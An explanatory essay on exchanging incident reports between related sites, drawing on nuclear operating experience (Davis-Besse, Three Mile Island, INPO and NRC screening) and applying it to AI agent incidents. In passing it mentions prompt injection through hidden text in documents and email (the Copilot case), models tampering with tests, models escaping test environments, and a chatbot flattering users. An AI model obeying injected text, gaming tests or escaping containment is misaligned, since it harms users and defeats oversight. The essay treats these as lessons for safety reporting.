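# Sharing Incident Reports Between Related Deployments: Telling Generic Lessons from Site-Specific Ones

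## Why operators of similar installations exchange incident reports

Companies that run nuclear plants tell one another when something goes wrong, so that the others can try to prevent the same failure at their own plants. The industry calls what it learns this way operating experience. Companies that train AI models, and the organisations that use those models, have more recently begun to exchange similar reports. In both fields, a report describes one event at one site, with that site's equipment, staff and habits, so readers have to work out which parts apply to their own.

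### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and the second unit at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania both had pressurised-water reactors made by Babcock & Wilcox (B&W). In these reactors, high pressure keeps the cooling water liquid at temperatures where it would otherwise boil. A tank called the pressuriser keeps the pressure steady with a pocket of steam above the water. A relief valve at the top of the tank opens if the pressure climbs too high and should close again when it drops.

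On 24 September 1977 Davis-Besse lost the water supply to its steam generator, which removes heat from the reactor's cooling water. The cooling water heated up and expanded, the pressure rose, and the relief valve opened as designed but then stuck open. Derivan, the shift supervisor that day, writes in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that the falling pressure let the water in the reactor boil, and the level in the pressurizer shot up even though the plant was losing water through the valve. The crew had learned never to let the pressurizer fill completely, since a full tank has no steam left to cushion changes in pressure. All five licensed operators agreed on the response, and they turned off the emergency pumps that were refilling the reactor. About twenty minutes passed before the crew stopped the leak by shutting a second valve, the block valve. The reactor had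 been running at only 9 percent power, and the event had no serious consequences.

At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, much the same thing began at Three Mile Island, with the reactor close to full power. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), the relief valve stuck open. A control room light showed that a signal had been sent to close the valve, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. When they saw the pressurizer filling, they cut the emergency flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The leak continued for more than two hours, much of the core was uncovered for long periods, and the metal cladding failed on around 90 percent of the fuel rods. Most of the radioactive material stayed inside the plant, and the commission expected a negligible effect on people's physical health. It estimated the cost at between $1 billion and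 $1.86 billion, even if the reactor could be repaired. It also found that the core would not have been damaged, despite the stuck valve, if the operators had left the pumps alone.

Several people had seen the danger. B&W and the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), both investigated the Davis-Besse event. Thirteen months before the accident, a senior engineer at B&W urged the company to give operators clearer instructions and warned that the same event at full power might well have uncovered the core. In January 1978 an NRC official warned that operators were likely to make this mistake. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, analysed the odd combination of a rising level and a falling pressure. His report went to B&W in April 1978, and the company took nine months to respond. None of these warnings reached the companies that ran B&W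 reactors. According to the President's Commission, relief valves stuck open nine times at B&W plants before the accident, and B&W did not tell its customers about those failures either. The commission called this a lack of "closure", meaning that people raised safety questions and studied them up to a point, but nobody made sure the answers reached those who needed them.

The commission also concluded that the B&W engineer's warning, if heeded, could have prevented the accident. That judgement about something that did not happen calls for some caution. Derivan discusses two earlier B&W memos, from November 1977. The first proposed guidelines for the pumps but did not mention that the pressurizer level had behaved unexpectedly. The reply defended the Davis-Besse crew as having followed their training, and it assumed that level and pressure move in the same direction during a leak. Operators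 would have learned from a notice based on those two memos to keep the pumps running, but not why their gauge was about to mislead them. Derivan is not neutral, since his own crew turned off the same pumps and he wants to clear the operators at Three Mile Island of blame. However, the Tennessee Valley Authority report was about the pressurizer behavior that the memos left out, so by the spring of 1978 B&W had everything it needed for a good warning, though in separate documents.

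Operators who rely only on their own plant's history will learn about rare events too late. By the time of the accident at Three Mile Island, American reactors had run for a total of more than 400 reactor-years. The President's Commission, drawing on a 1974 risk study, wrote that the industry should have expected such an accident within that time. No single plant operates for 400 years, so for any one operator, any warning signs the industry had accumulated had mostly appeared at other plants.

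### Incidents, near misses and generic lessons

An incident is an unwanted event at an installation or with an AI system, whether or not it did any harm. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, defines "event" similarly in its safety guide on operating experience. Its definition includes events with only potential consequences, provided these are "not negligible from the point of view of protection and safety". A near miss, such as the one at Davis-Besse in 1977, is an incident that could have done harm but did not. The IAEA encourages plants to report near misses because they can teach what would otherwise be learned from a serious accident.

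A generic lesson is the part of an incident's explanation that could hold at other sites, while site-specific detail depends on conditions found only where the incident happened. The nuclear industry has long made this distinction. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an American industry body, took over a network for sorting event reports that others had begun after Three Mile Island. INPO's *Significant Event Evaluation and Information Network (SEE-IN) Program Description* (1982) counts a type of event as generic if it occurs even where details of design or procedure differ. This test is sensible because a reader who looks for a difference between two plants will always find one.

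Related deployments are installations that share a design, an AI model, a supplier or a way of working, so one may fail in the same way as another. In AI, a developer trains a model, and a deployer runs a model in its own product or work. The deployer often uses another organisation's model and may know very little about how it was made.

### Four ways in which two installations can be related

Engineers who study why several components fail together look for a coupling factor, which is something the components share that exposes them all to the same cause. Typical examples are design, hardware, maintenance and environment. The idea also applies to whole sites.

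The most obvious link between installations is a common design, as with Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island. For AI systems, the equivalent is a common model. Suppose a bank and a travel agency both build customer assistants on the same model, and the bank discovers that certain wording hidden in an uploaded document makes the model disregard its instructions. The travel agency's assistant may well do the same, even though the companies are otherwise unconnected.

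Sites with quite different main equipment can still share a supplier or a component. Nuclear plants keep diesel generators in reserve in case they lose outside power, and the NRC names Fairbanks Morse, Worthington and General Motors among the manufacturers. A weak part in one maker's engine concerns every plant that bought it, whichever company built the reactor. The same is true of counterfeit parts, which the IAEA also wants plants to report. In AI, two developers with separate models might buy the same software for their evaluation environments. These are the computer systems, meant to be closed off, in which developers test models (models broke out of such systems in 2026). A security flaw in the vendor's software would be exposed to both developers' models.

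Operators of similar installations may also have the same procedures and training. Derivan writes that B&W taught operators on its simulator, and that an operator who broke the rule about filling the pressurizer would fail the company's certification exam. By his count, about a dozen operators, at two plants and eighteen months apart, made the same wrong choice and believed it was right, which is hard to explain by individual carelessness. AI developers also use some of the same training methods, even when their models differ. If two developers reward a model whenever its program passes an automatic test, either's model may learn to tamper with the test, so a report from one is useful to the other.

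Finally, two sites can have similar surroundings. Plants on the same coast can both lose cooling water when seaweed or jellyfish clog the intakes, even if their reactors differ. The NRC gives a related reason for pooling failure records for diesel generators from several manufacturers. A difference in design may remove one shared weakness, but machines that back each other up will probably still have a similar environment and common maintenance practices. For an AI agent, a model that takes actions on its own, the surroundings are largely the accounts and permissions that the deployer gives it. Two firms with rival models may both let an agent read email from strangers and delete customer records. If a malicious message leads one agent to wipe a database, the other firm has good reason to check what its own agent can delete.

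Some of these links are much easier to see than others. A utility knows who built its reactor, and a deployer usually knows whose model it runs. The deployer is far less likely to know how the developer trained the model or which vendors the developer used, so it may be unable to tell that a report about another company's model is relevant to the one it runs.

### One incident, several causes

Most incidents have more than one cause, and some causes apply to more installations than others. The Davis-Besse event had at least three causes, and two circumstances kept it mild.

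| Cause or circumstance at Davis-Besse | Where else it could hold |
|---|---|
| The relief valve stuck open | Other B&W plants |
| The pressurizer level rose while the plant was losing water | Pressurised-water reactors more widely; Derivan writes that Westinghouse, a rival maker, had not understood this behaviour either |
| The crew followed a rule against letting the pressurizer fill | Crews with the same B&W training |
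| The reactor was at 9 percent power | Only there, on that day |
| The crew closed the block valve after about twenty minutes | Only there, on that day |

Each row can be classed fairly clearly as generic or local, though the event as a whole can't usefully be. The factors in the bottom two rows account for the mild outcome, and a reader who judged the event by its outcome would have set it aside as minor. The B&W engineer took a better approach in his memo. He asked what would have happened if power had not been low and everything else had been the same.

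Details can also look more local than they are. Three Mile Island's own relief valve had stuck open about a year before the accident, and the plant responded by installing the indicator light that later confused the crew. Other plants may not have had that light, but any plant might have an indicator that shows the command sent to a valve instead of the valve's position, and the lesson applies more widely when stated that way. A lesson can also be stated too generally. "Operators misread an instrument" is true of many accidents but doesn't help another plant decide what to check.

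Investigators already make a similar division inside a single plant. For events serious enough to need a full analysis of causes, the IAEA asks for both the "extent of condition" (how far similar conditions exist elsewhere at the installation) and the "extent of cause" (what else the underlying cause could affect). At Davis-Besse, the condition was a faulty valve, so assessing its extent would have meant checking other valves. The cause of the crew's decision was a training rule, which could affect any emergency in which operators rely on the pressurizer level. The IAEA also advises plants not to dismiss outside reports solely because the design or equipment differs.

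### From one site to another

A lesson passes from one site to another in five steps. The site where the incident happened writes a report. Someone, often a central body, screens the report and passes it on if it may matter elsewhere. The receiving site reviews whether the same thing could happen there, and acts if it could.

Problems can start when the report is written. Davis-Besse reported its event, but Derivan recalls that the NRC's regional office objected because the report did not describe turning off the pumps as an error. The main author had been in the control room, had the same training as the crew, and saw no error. B&W and the NRC then examined the event but, as the utilities later found out, passed on no guidance about what operators should do.

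Even a better warning might have had no effect at Three Mile Island. The President's Commission found that the technical analysts who screened reports from other plants had no nuclear background and no instructions for the task. Their summaries sometimes took months to reach the right person, and the man responsible in the training department often left them for several more months because he had other work. The department held one two-hour class a year on events at other plants. The utility had a 1978 B&W analysis of one kind of small leak, but it misread the analysis and wrote the mistake into the emergency procedure that the operators had on the day of the accident.

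## Writing a report that another site can judge

An engineer judging a report from another plant, mostly from the text alone, needs to know what happened and in what order, why it happened, which features of the equipment it depended on, what ended it, and what the site has changed since. It also helps if the writer says where else it could happen.

In its guidelines for nuclear fuel facilities, the IAEA (2024) describes a site that cut up contaminated metal with a plasma cutter while a filtration system drew off the smoke and dust. A fire broke out in the filtration system and destroyed it. The cutting produced particles too small for the spark arrester to stop, and greasy metal could give off oil vapour that settled on the filters. The operator switched to cold cutting. A plant with a different cutter can still learn from this example because it includes the spark arrester's limits. Without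 that detail, readers whose plant had a spark arrester might have thought they were safe. However, the example omits how the fire ended. If a sprinkler put it out, a plant with no sprinkler near its filters is at greater risk.

### The format of an IRS report

Nuclear regulators exchange reports through the International Reporting System for Operating Experience (IRS), which the IAEA runs jointly with the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency. The current rules for writers are in the IAEA's *IRS Guidelines* (2022). The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The Role of the UK National Coordinators* (2021) contains a seven-part template for British IRS reports. The IAEA explains nearly the same parts at greater length in its guidelines for FINAS, the sister system for fuel facilities. It revised those guidelines partly to make them consistent with the IRS.

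The British template opens with a title, the date, the plant's name, the type and capacity of the reactor, and whether the plant was under construction, operating or shut down. In its safety guide, the IAEA also wants the manufacturer and the model or part number of the equipment involved. These details are the quickest way for a reader with the same part to recognise the problem. The first numbered part is an abstract of no more than about 25 lines, covering the event, its importance for safety, the causes, the lessons and the corrective actions.

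The second part is a narrative that describes the facility and then the event. The IAEA tells FINAS writers to use descriptive names for equipment, since another country's engineers won't know a plant's internal codes. Writers give the state of the plant beforehand, the timing of each failure, and what the staff did, including what went well and any delay before someone understood the problem. The IAEA also wants the staff's reasoning at the time. In the dispute over the Davis-Besse report, a plain account of what the crew saw and why they acted on it would have been more useful to other plants than a verdict on whether they had erred.

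The third part consists of codes for searching the database. They cover nine subjects, including the failed system, the failed component, the cause and the recovery. The IAEA's 106-page *Manual for IRS Coding* (2022) explains the IRS codes. The FINAS list now includes artificial intelligence among the components that can fail. Codes help readers find a report, but they are too coarse to show whether it applies to their site.

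The fourth part, the safety assessment, covers the event's actual and possible consequences, the barriers it broke or weakened, and the barrier that finally stopped it. A site without that last barrier may be in more danger than the site that had the event. The possible consequences matter because local conditions may explain a mild outcome, like the one at Davis-Besse. If the operator and the regulator assess a FINAS event differently, the report must mention the disagreement. If the event has happened before, the writer explains why the earlier fix did not work.

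The fifth part gives the causes. A direct cause is the failure or action that immediately produced the event. A root cause is more fundamental, and correcting it should prevent a recurrence. The IAEA also recognises "causal factors", which are worth correcting even though correcting them alone would not have prevented the event. The writer draws lessons from the causes in the sixth part and lists the actions taken in the seventh, grouped into immediate actions, interim actions, and those meant to stop the event from happening again.

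None of the seven parts is reserved for the writer's opinion on where else the event could occur. The IAEA wants FINAS lessons to be practical for other facilities, and a writer can file a report under "generic problems of safety interest", but it's easy to do both without describing any other plant where the event could happen. The *Notable Event Report* used at Jefferson Lab, an American physics laboratory, includes a more direct question about whether other areas have similar equipment, and a "yes" leads to a check of that equipment. The question covers only the laboratory itself, and the writer of an IRS report can't know what every other plant has installed. But the writer knows what the event depended on, and could say, for example, that the event is relevant to any plant that filters the air from hot cutting.

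### Reports that were too general

Filling in every part of a report does not guarantee enough detail. In *Identification of Common Cause Initiating Events Using the NEA IRS Database*, written for the Swedish nuclear regulator, Kulig, Tomic and Nyman (2007) searched the IRS for events in which a single cause, such as a fire, both disturbed a plant and damaged a safety system needed to handle the disturbance. Most of the reports described a disturbance and several failed systems, and the researchers had to establish whether the failures were connected or coincidental.

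The reports were good enough to show that many of the connections ran through systems that other systems depended on, above all electrical power and controls. But the regulator notes in the study's foreword that some "very tricky events" still needed deeper analysis, mostly because the database summarised events "on a rather general level". The details had to come from experts at the plants concerned.

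This remark came from experienced users, who did not count how many reports fell short. The events dated from 2006 or earlier, before the IRS guidelines of 2010 and 2022, so newer reports may well be better. The study's purpose was also unusually demanding, and a plant that only needs to know which valve to inspect can manage with less detail. Even so, a receiving site often faces the same difficulty as the Swedish researchers. It must find out whether one failure led to another through a connection that also exists at its own plant, and a general summary may not describe that connection.

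Some of the vagueness is deliberate. The Office for Nuclear Regulation prefers reports general enough to contain nothing subject to export controls, and the IAEA bars details that could reveal how a fuel facility is protected. The early IRS rules, in the OECD's *Operation of a Nuclear Power Plant Incident Reporting System*, partly remedied this by letting any participating country ask for more information through the NEA, which then sent the answer to all the others.

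### What a report about an AI agent needs

Different details matter for an AI agent. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes of agent incidents into three groups. System factors come from how people built the agent, including its training and its standing instructions (the system prompt). Contextual factors come from the agent's task, its tools and the information it finds. Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in the agent's behaviour, such as overlooking a message or choosing a bad plan. The term does not imply that the agent thinks as a person does.

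To tell these causes apart, investigators need records that outsiders rarely have. Ezell and colleagues separate what belongs in a report from what the developer or deployer should keep in case investigators ask for it.

| Information | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, and settings such as how random its answers are | Training methods and data; changes between versions |
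| Instructions | Prompts, with sensitive parts removed | Full prompts from the deployer and the user |
| Tools | Name, version, and the actions each tool allows | What the agent did with the tool, and any errors |
| Permissions | What access each tool requires, such as a login | How the agent obtained that access |
| Activity logs | Extracts that reveal nothing private | All inputs and outputs, with times |
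| Surrounding software | Relevant records from filters and other components | The code and a history of changes to it |

Two incidents from 2025 show why a report should distinguish faults in the model from faults in its instructions. In April, OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, which then began to flatter users excessively. OpenAI suspected a combination of training changes. A fault from training is present wherever the model is deployed, so any deployer using the new version had reason to check its own product. In May, xAI's chatbot Grok brought up alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and xAI blamed a change to the system prompt. A deployer running the same model with its own instructions had much less cause for concern. A reader could not tell these cases apart from a report that gave only the chatbot's name and its odd behaviour.

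Scaffolding is the software around the model that passes information between the model and its tools. It can cause an incident even when the model works well, for instance by not passing on an error message the model needed.

Logs matter most when several explanations fit the same outcome. In 2025, researchers found that hidden instructions in an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to its users' mailboxes, disclose confidential data. Ezell and colleagues point out that the public notices left it unclear why Copilot complied. It may have mistaken the hidden text for a request from its user, or recognised the text as malicious and obeyed anyway. Clearer labelling of outside text might fix the first problem but probably not the second, so another company could not tell from the notices whether its own defences would work. The model's written reasoning could help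 show which happened, though such reasoning does not always match the process that produced the answer.

People investigating an AI agent's failure have one advantage over nuclear engineers, who can't rerun an accident. If the investigators have the same model version, inputs and software, they can often repeat the failed run and change one condition at a time.

### A quick report or a complete one

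Under the early IRS rules, a country could send a short report within a month, but a detailed one had to follow, normally within three months of the incident. During the 1980s, specialists in human error and risk calculation also began to use the database. According to the IAEA, users came to expect more from each report, and the deadlines became looser as a result. The American regulator, the NRC, still uses both kinds of report. It issues preliminary notifications promptly, while plants have 60 days to submit a detailed report with root causes.

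The argument for sharing reports quickly is that related sites keep running in the meantime. This matters especially for AI, because a fault in a model can appear at every deployer on the same day. Records may also disappear. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, so a deployer that learned of a fault after three months might no longer be able to tell whether it had been affected.

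However, the first explanation is often wrong. The cause of GPT-4o's flattery was not obvious even to OpenAI, whose changes had each looked beneficial on their own. An early report that attributed the flattery to one change could have led other developers to investigate the wrong cause.

The IAEA's list of contents for a preliminary report largely avoids this problem. It includes the sequence of events, the immediate actions, a first view of the significance and a contact for questions, but no causes. Within a day, a deployer could similarly name the model version and the tool, describe what the agent did, and say that the cause is still unknown. Other deployers can act on that, since switching off a tool for a week usually causes little disruption. The main risk is that nobody writes the fuller report once the incident seems less urgent, so the duty to follow up is worth copying too.

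### Removing names without losing the details

Removing identifying details from a report helps people describe mistakes more freely and protects customers, whose private messages may appear in an AI agent's logs. Personal names are easy to leave out, because a reader at another site can learn from the fact that a contractor did the maintenance without knowing the contractor's name. The *Nevada ORPS Report Writer Guidelines* require staff at a US Department of Energy site to use job titles instead of names, but still to explain who did what.

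Product names need to stay in the report, because without the part number or the model version, readers can't tell whether they have the same product. Only a few companies develop leading AI models, so the version will usually identify the developer. There is no good way to avoid this, because a warning about an unnamed model is of little use to the people who run it.

A site's name is useful mainly to readers who have further questions, such as the ones the Swedish researchers had to ask the plants. A central body could keep the name confidential and pass the questions on to the site, much as the NEA did with requests for information.

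Another solution is to keep the details but restrict who can read them. The IAEA limits FINAS reports to registered users so that members can exchange information openly and quickly. The early IRS also had a "confidential" class of reports that went only to named recipients. This suits nuclear power, where the operators are few and known to their regulators. A closed list would leave out most of the businesses that run AI agents, so an incident involving an agent may need both a full report for a small group and a short notice for everyone else.

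### An invented example: the wrong refunds

Suppose an online shop has an AI agent that answers customers and can pay refunds of up to $100. On the Saturday of a big sale, the agent refunds 340 customers whose parcels have already arrived. It looks up deliveries through a connector, software that the shop bought from a vendor. The connector has passed its hourly request limit and is returning blank records. On Monday an accountant notices the unusual refund total and cuts off the agent's access to payments.

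Ezell and colleagues describe a milder case, in which a limit on requests keeps a support agent from seeing a customer's orders, so the agent gives generic advice instead. The shop's agent did more damage because other things were wrong too. The shop finds five causes.

| Cause | Relation along which it could travel | Who should check |
|---|---|---|
| Over its limit, the connector returned a blank record instead of an error | Shared supplier | Users of this connector, whatever their model |
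| The model took a blank record to mean that the parcel was lost | Common model | Deployers of the same version, including those outside retail |
| The instructions, copied from a popular template, told the agent to settle every complaint in one conversation | Same way of working | Deployers that use the template |
| The agent could pay without a person's approval | Similar surroundings | Deployers whose agents have similar permissions |
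| The shop's policy page still carried an old Christmas offer of instant refunds | None | This shop only |

The shop now has to find out how much each cause contributed, so it replays 50 of the conversations on the same model version, with the blank records but without the template's instruction or the Christmas offer. The agent still pays the refund in 46 of them. The template and the offer therefore made little difference, and in the IAEA's terms they are at most causal factors. Correcting any one of the connector, the model or the permission would probably have prevented nearly all of the refunds. If the agent had stopped paying in the replays, the shop would have had to warn people about the template or accept that its own policy page was to blame.

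The full report would include all five causes, the replays, and the fact that an accountant, not an automatic alarm, stopped the payments. Other deployers need only this:

> Vendor V's order-lookup connector (version 4.1) returns blank delivery records with no error message when it passes its hourly limit. An agent running Model M (version 2.3) took these to mean parcels were lost and paid refunds without human approval. Sites whose agents can make payments based on a lookup should test them with a blank record. Until an agent passes, a person should approve any payment with a blank record.

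The first sentence lets readers recognise the connector, the model and the permission. The second gives them a test that works even if they use a different connector and model. The notice omits the shop's name and the number of refunds because nobody needs them to run the test. If it had said only that an agent paid wrong refunds because of a data problem, readers would have had nothing to check.

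## Central collection and screening in nuclear power

After the accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC required every American utility to check events at other companies' plants for problems that could affect its own. American plants alone produced several thousand event reports a year. In *Use of INPO SEE-IN Program (Generic Letter No. 82-04)* (1982), the NRC acknowledged that sorting them all would be expensive for any one utility and endorsed a scheme in which INPO did the first sorting for everyone. Utilities could then concentrate on their own events and those INPO picked out, though they still had to decide what each one meant for their own plant.

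Another advantage of central screening is that a failure that occurs once a decade at one plant may reach a central reader several times a year. But many plants then depend on one decision, and if the central body dismisses a report, the operators who needed it may never see it.

### Who reports to whom

An American plant notifies the NRC of a serious event immediately and later submits a detailed licensee event report. Suppliers must report defects in safety equipment. The NRC normally publishes these reports on its website, while the other reporting channels are mostly confidential. Operators accept the publicity because federal rules require the reports and they need the NRC's licence to run a plant.

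| Channel | Who reports | Who can read the reports |
|---|---|---|
| NRC | American plants and their suppliers | Anyone, in most cases |
| INPO | American plants and some foreign utilities | Members and participants; the NRC sees some documents |
| World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) | Operators around the world | Member operators |
| Owners' groups | Utilities with one type of reactor | Those utilities, often with the manufacturer |
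| IRS | A national coordinator in each country | Registered users in participating countries |

In 1982 plants mailed their licensee event reports to INPO and the NRC at the same time, so INPO did not have to wait for the agency to process them. INPO also had a named contact at each utility, who answered questions and could supply the plant's internal incident reports. If a utility did not intend to tell the other plants about an important event, INPO asked its permission to post a preliminary notice. A company is more willing to hand over an internal report that describes its staff's mistakes if only other operators will read it. It also has an interest in its competitors' safety, because a bad accident at any plant harms the whole industry. But because the sharing is confidential, outsiders can't check what INPO chose to pass on.

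INPO and the NRC have a formal agreement on how they work together. The NRC's commissioners want an assessment of the agency's reactor oversight by December 2028, and have told staff to review the agreement after that assessment.

Nuclear operators founded WANO in 1989, three years after the Chernobyl accident, to do internationally what INPO did in the United States. Its members exchange event reports and inspect one another's plants in confidence. Regulators are not members. The NEA and IAEA's *Nuclear Power Plant Operating Experiences from the IAEA/NEA Incident Reporting System 2015-2017* (2020) notes that regulators typically have fewer sources of operating experience than operators do.

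An owners' group deals with problems specific to one reactor design, and its members share the cost of studying them. It is well suited to passing on the kind of warning that B&W's customers never received before 1979. INPO included the owners' groups on its computer network, and before recommending action on an event, it checked whether one of them was already working on the problem.

Reporting to the IRS is voluntary. The national coordinator submits a report if an event seems to be of international interest, so the coordinator's judgement is a screen. NEA and IAEA restrict access to the IRS, as with FINAS, to encourage openness about incidents. Readers include manufacturers and research institutes as well as regulators and utilities.

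### INPO's screening sheet

INPO called its network SEE-IN, short for Significant Event Evaluation and Information Network. In 1982 it received about 5,000 licensee event reports, or 20 every working day. There had been only 900 in 1973. INPO attributed the increase mainly to stricter reporting rules and a larger number of plants, so it is a poor measure of how much more dangerous reactors had become.

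A reviewer who knew the equipment compared each report with a one-page sheet of criteria.

| Category | Main criteria | What INPO did next |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | Failures in systems that back each other up, during one event; several failures with a common cause; three or more failures that tests would easily have missed; an event that unfolded very differently from expectations; conditions outside the plant's design limits; an event that could have been worse in other circumstances; errors due to a fundamental misunderstanding | Detailed analysis |
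| Conditionally significant | A single failure in a system with no backup; two apparently unrelated failures; a radiation release or exposure; a design or manufacturing defect; a long shutdown or major damage; activation of emergency safety equipment; a type of event that keeps recurring | Further questions, then a decision either way |
| Not significant | A single failure in a system with a backup; minor leaks; ordinary staff errors; weak earthquake supports for pipes; equipment slightly out of tolerance; environmental events without radiation | Second review |

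The 1977 event at Davis-Besse would have met at least two of the top-row criteria, because it took an unexpected course and because of what could have happened at full power. It arguably would have met a third, because the crew misunderstood what was happening. INPO wrote the sheet with Three Mile Island in mind, so the Davis-Besse event is not an independent test of the criteria.

Each criterion in the middle row came with follow-up questions. For a single failure in a system with no backup, the reviewer had to establish whether it had broken a barrier that holds in radioactive material or led to a major disturbance. For a recurring problem, the reviewer asked whether it was happening more often than expected and whether the rate was rising. The reviewer also considered whether the event could occur at other plants and how generic it was by INPO's definition.

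This was the only category in which INPO explicitly told reviewers to weigh how generic an event was. An event could therefore be rated significant because it had been dangerous at one unusual plant, while a small maintenance problem common to dozens of plants could be rated "not significant". INPO recognised that small, common problems could be screened out, and it sent separate Operations and Maintenance Reminders about some of the problems it had dismissed, although these were not officially part of SEE-IN.

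One reviewer could send a licensee event report on for analysis, but dismissing it required two. A second person independently screened every report that the first had marked as not significant, and if they disagreed, the report stayed open. This made sense because a wrongly dismissed report went back into the files without analysis, whereas an unnecessary analysis only wasted some engineers' time, and they could still conclude that nobody needed to act.

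INPO expected reviewers to use their judgement as well as the sheet. It warned that even a straightforward report sometimes contained hints of an obscure safety problem. In such cases the reviewer was supposed to call the utility or the reactor's manufacturer, or look up the design.

### Two grades of notice

INPO issued a *Significant Event Report* as soon as screening identified an event as significant. It posted the report on Nuclear Notepad, a messaging system that utilities reached from a computer terminal over a telephone line. INPO did this to warn other plants early and let them comment or point out errors while it was still studying the event.

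INPO issued a *Significant Operating Experience Report* later, and only if the analysis showed that other plants should act. This short document identified the original report, summarised the event, explained why it mattered and made recommendations. INPO colour-coded each report by how urgently utilities should review it: red for immediate attention, yellow for prompt and green for normal. It described what a plant should achieve and left each utility to decide whether the recommendation applied and how to carry it out. During its regular evaluations of utilities, INPO also checked what they had done about these reports.

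INPO and the affected utility shared responsibility for the analysis done between the two notices, and the manufacturer helped if necessary. For a major event, INPO sent a team to the plant for two to five days to interview staff and collect instrument records.

INPO estimated that 3 to 4 percent of events received detailed analysis, which is 150 to 200 a year out of about 5,000 reports. Even fewer led to recommendations. The percentage reflects how many events INPO's reviewers thought worth a close look, which may differ from the share that had lessons for other plants.

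### The NRC's two levels

The NRC has its own screening programme, which started in 2005 and is also linked to Davis-Besse. In 2002 workers at the plant discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a large cavity in the reactor's steel lid. The NRC's *Reactor Operating Experience Program* (2012), the policy behind the programme, traces it to the recommendations of the task force that studied the lessons of that event.

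The NRC's *NRR Reactor Operating Experience Program* (2019), usually called LIC-401, describes the procedure in detail. A team called the Clearinghouse collects reports and meets regularly to screen them. Besides American event reports, it considers inspection findings, INPO documents, IRS reports and major incidents in other industries, such as aviation and chemicals.

The team assigns a report to Level 1 if it seems neither significant for safety nor generic. Level 1 reports still go by email to staff with expertise or an interest in the subject. Level 2 is for reports that may be significant or generic and need further evaluation. If the members disagree, the team leader takes a poll.

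One test for Level 2 uses the probability of damage to the reactor core. If an event has disturbed the plant, such as a loss of outside power, analysts estimate how likely it was to end in core damage, given which equipment was working at the time. If equipment was broken but nothing disturbed the plant, they estimate how much the fault added to the probability of core damage while it lasted:

> added probability = (yearly risk with the fault − normal yearly risk) × fraction of a year the fault lasted

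In both cases the threshold is one in a million. The Clearinghouse should also consider Level 2 if the yearly frequency of a large, early release of radioactive material rises by at least one in ten million, if inspectors rated a finding above green (the lowest of their four colours), or if the event scores at least 1 on the international scale for nuclear events.

There are also 16 qualitative criteria for events whose risk is hard to express as a probability. They include the serious loss of a safety function, an unexpected response by the plant, harmful actions by operators, a possible pattern of similar events, a new way for equipment to fail, and counterfeit parts. An expert on the subject can also ask for Level 2. LIC-401 has no definition of "generic" comparable to INPO's, so the Clearinghouse has more freedom to decide what counts as generic.

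If too little is known about an event, the team gives it Level 1, marks it "continue to follow" and screens it again later, for instance after the plant finishes its root cause analysis. The team can therefore accept a quick preliminary report without having to make a final decision on it.

LIC-401 sets a target of screening and distributing more than 90 percent of reports within 10 days and all of them within 30. For a licensee event report, this time is presumably added to the 60 days the plant has to write it. Other plants may therefore wait more than two months for a full account of the causes, even if everyone meets their deadlines.

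INPO's notices went straight to the plants, but most of the NRC's messages go to its own inspectors and technical staff. The NRC tells plants about an event through a "generic communication", which may be an information notice, or a bulletin or generic letter that can require a response. An evaluation can also lead to changes in inspections or, rarely, to a new rule.

### How the procedure works in practice

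NRC staff had stopped following parts of LIC-401 before the current version appeared, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Use of Operating Experience* (2025). Under LIC-401, a Level 2 report typically becomes an "Issue for Resolution", which a manager evaluates and closes with a memorandum. Staff told the auditors that nobody had used this process since 2018, a year before the NRC approved the current version in 2019. The accompanying handbook dated from 2011 and had many dead links. To fill the gaps, staff had written 11 informal instruction sheets, including one for Level 2 screening, but not everyone used them. The agency formally evaluated the programme every two years from 2006 to 2012, then stopped for lack of resources.

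The NRC Office of the Inspector General nevertheless concluded that the agency used operating experience effectively in its inspections of emergency diesel generators, the subject of the audit. The office examined 94 minor inspection findings about diesels from 2019 to 2024 and found no continuous rise. This is reassuring about the diesels but much weaker evidence that the screening works, since a warning that the Clearinghouse missed would not necessarily show up in the number of inspection findings.

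The NRC's *Staff Response to Recommendations from OIG-25-A-10* accepted all seven of the auditors' recommendations. Staff promised to describe the current screening process by June 2026, either in a new version of LIC-401 or in the handbook for the policy above it. They were waiting for decisions about reorganising the agency. Valve Magazine (2026) reported in February that the NRC hoped to carry out the reorganisation by the end of September. The 2019 revision of LIC-401 still appears to be the latest. A related procedure, the NRC's *Procedures for Handling Deficiency Reports* (2025), now refers to LIC-401 less often, though the agency describes this only as removing unnecessary references.

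The Clearinghouse may also receive less information. In March 2026 the commissioners voted to scale back the inspection programme. The NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* puts the reduction in baseline inspection hours at 38 percent, counting some related changes, and justifies it partly by the better performance of American plants. Fewer hours will probably mean fewer findings to screen. That may not matter if the plants themselves report the problems that inspectors no longer have time to find.

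### Two invented events

The following examples apply INPO's 1982 sheet and the NRC's 2019 criteria to the same events. INPO may well use different criteria today.

In the first example, a plant has two emergency diesel generators, and one fails to start during a routine test. An operator had left its fuel valve almost closed after the previous test, 28 days earlier. The other generator works normally.

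INPO's reviewer would probably mark this event as not significant, because it is a single failure in a system with a backup, caused by an ordinary slip. A cautious reviewer could call it significant because a power cut during those four weeks would have made it far more serious, which is one of the criteria. But the same is true of almost any broken backup equipment, so if reviewers read the criterion that broadly, they would mark few events as not significant.

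The NRC's analysts would take account of how long the diesel was out of service. Suppose the plant's normal risk of core damage is 2 in 100,000 a year, and that it rises to 6 in 100,000 with one diesel unavailable. The fault adds 4 in 100,000 a year for 28 days:

> 0.00004 × 28/365 ≈ 0.000003

That is about three in a million, so the event is a candidate for Level 2. If the crew had found the valve within nine days, the figure would have been just under one in a million.

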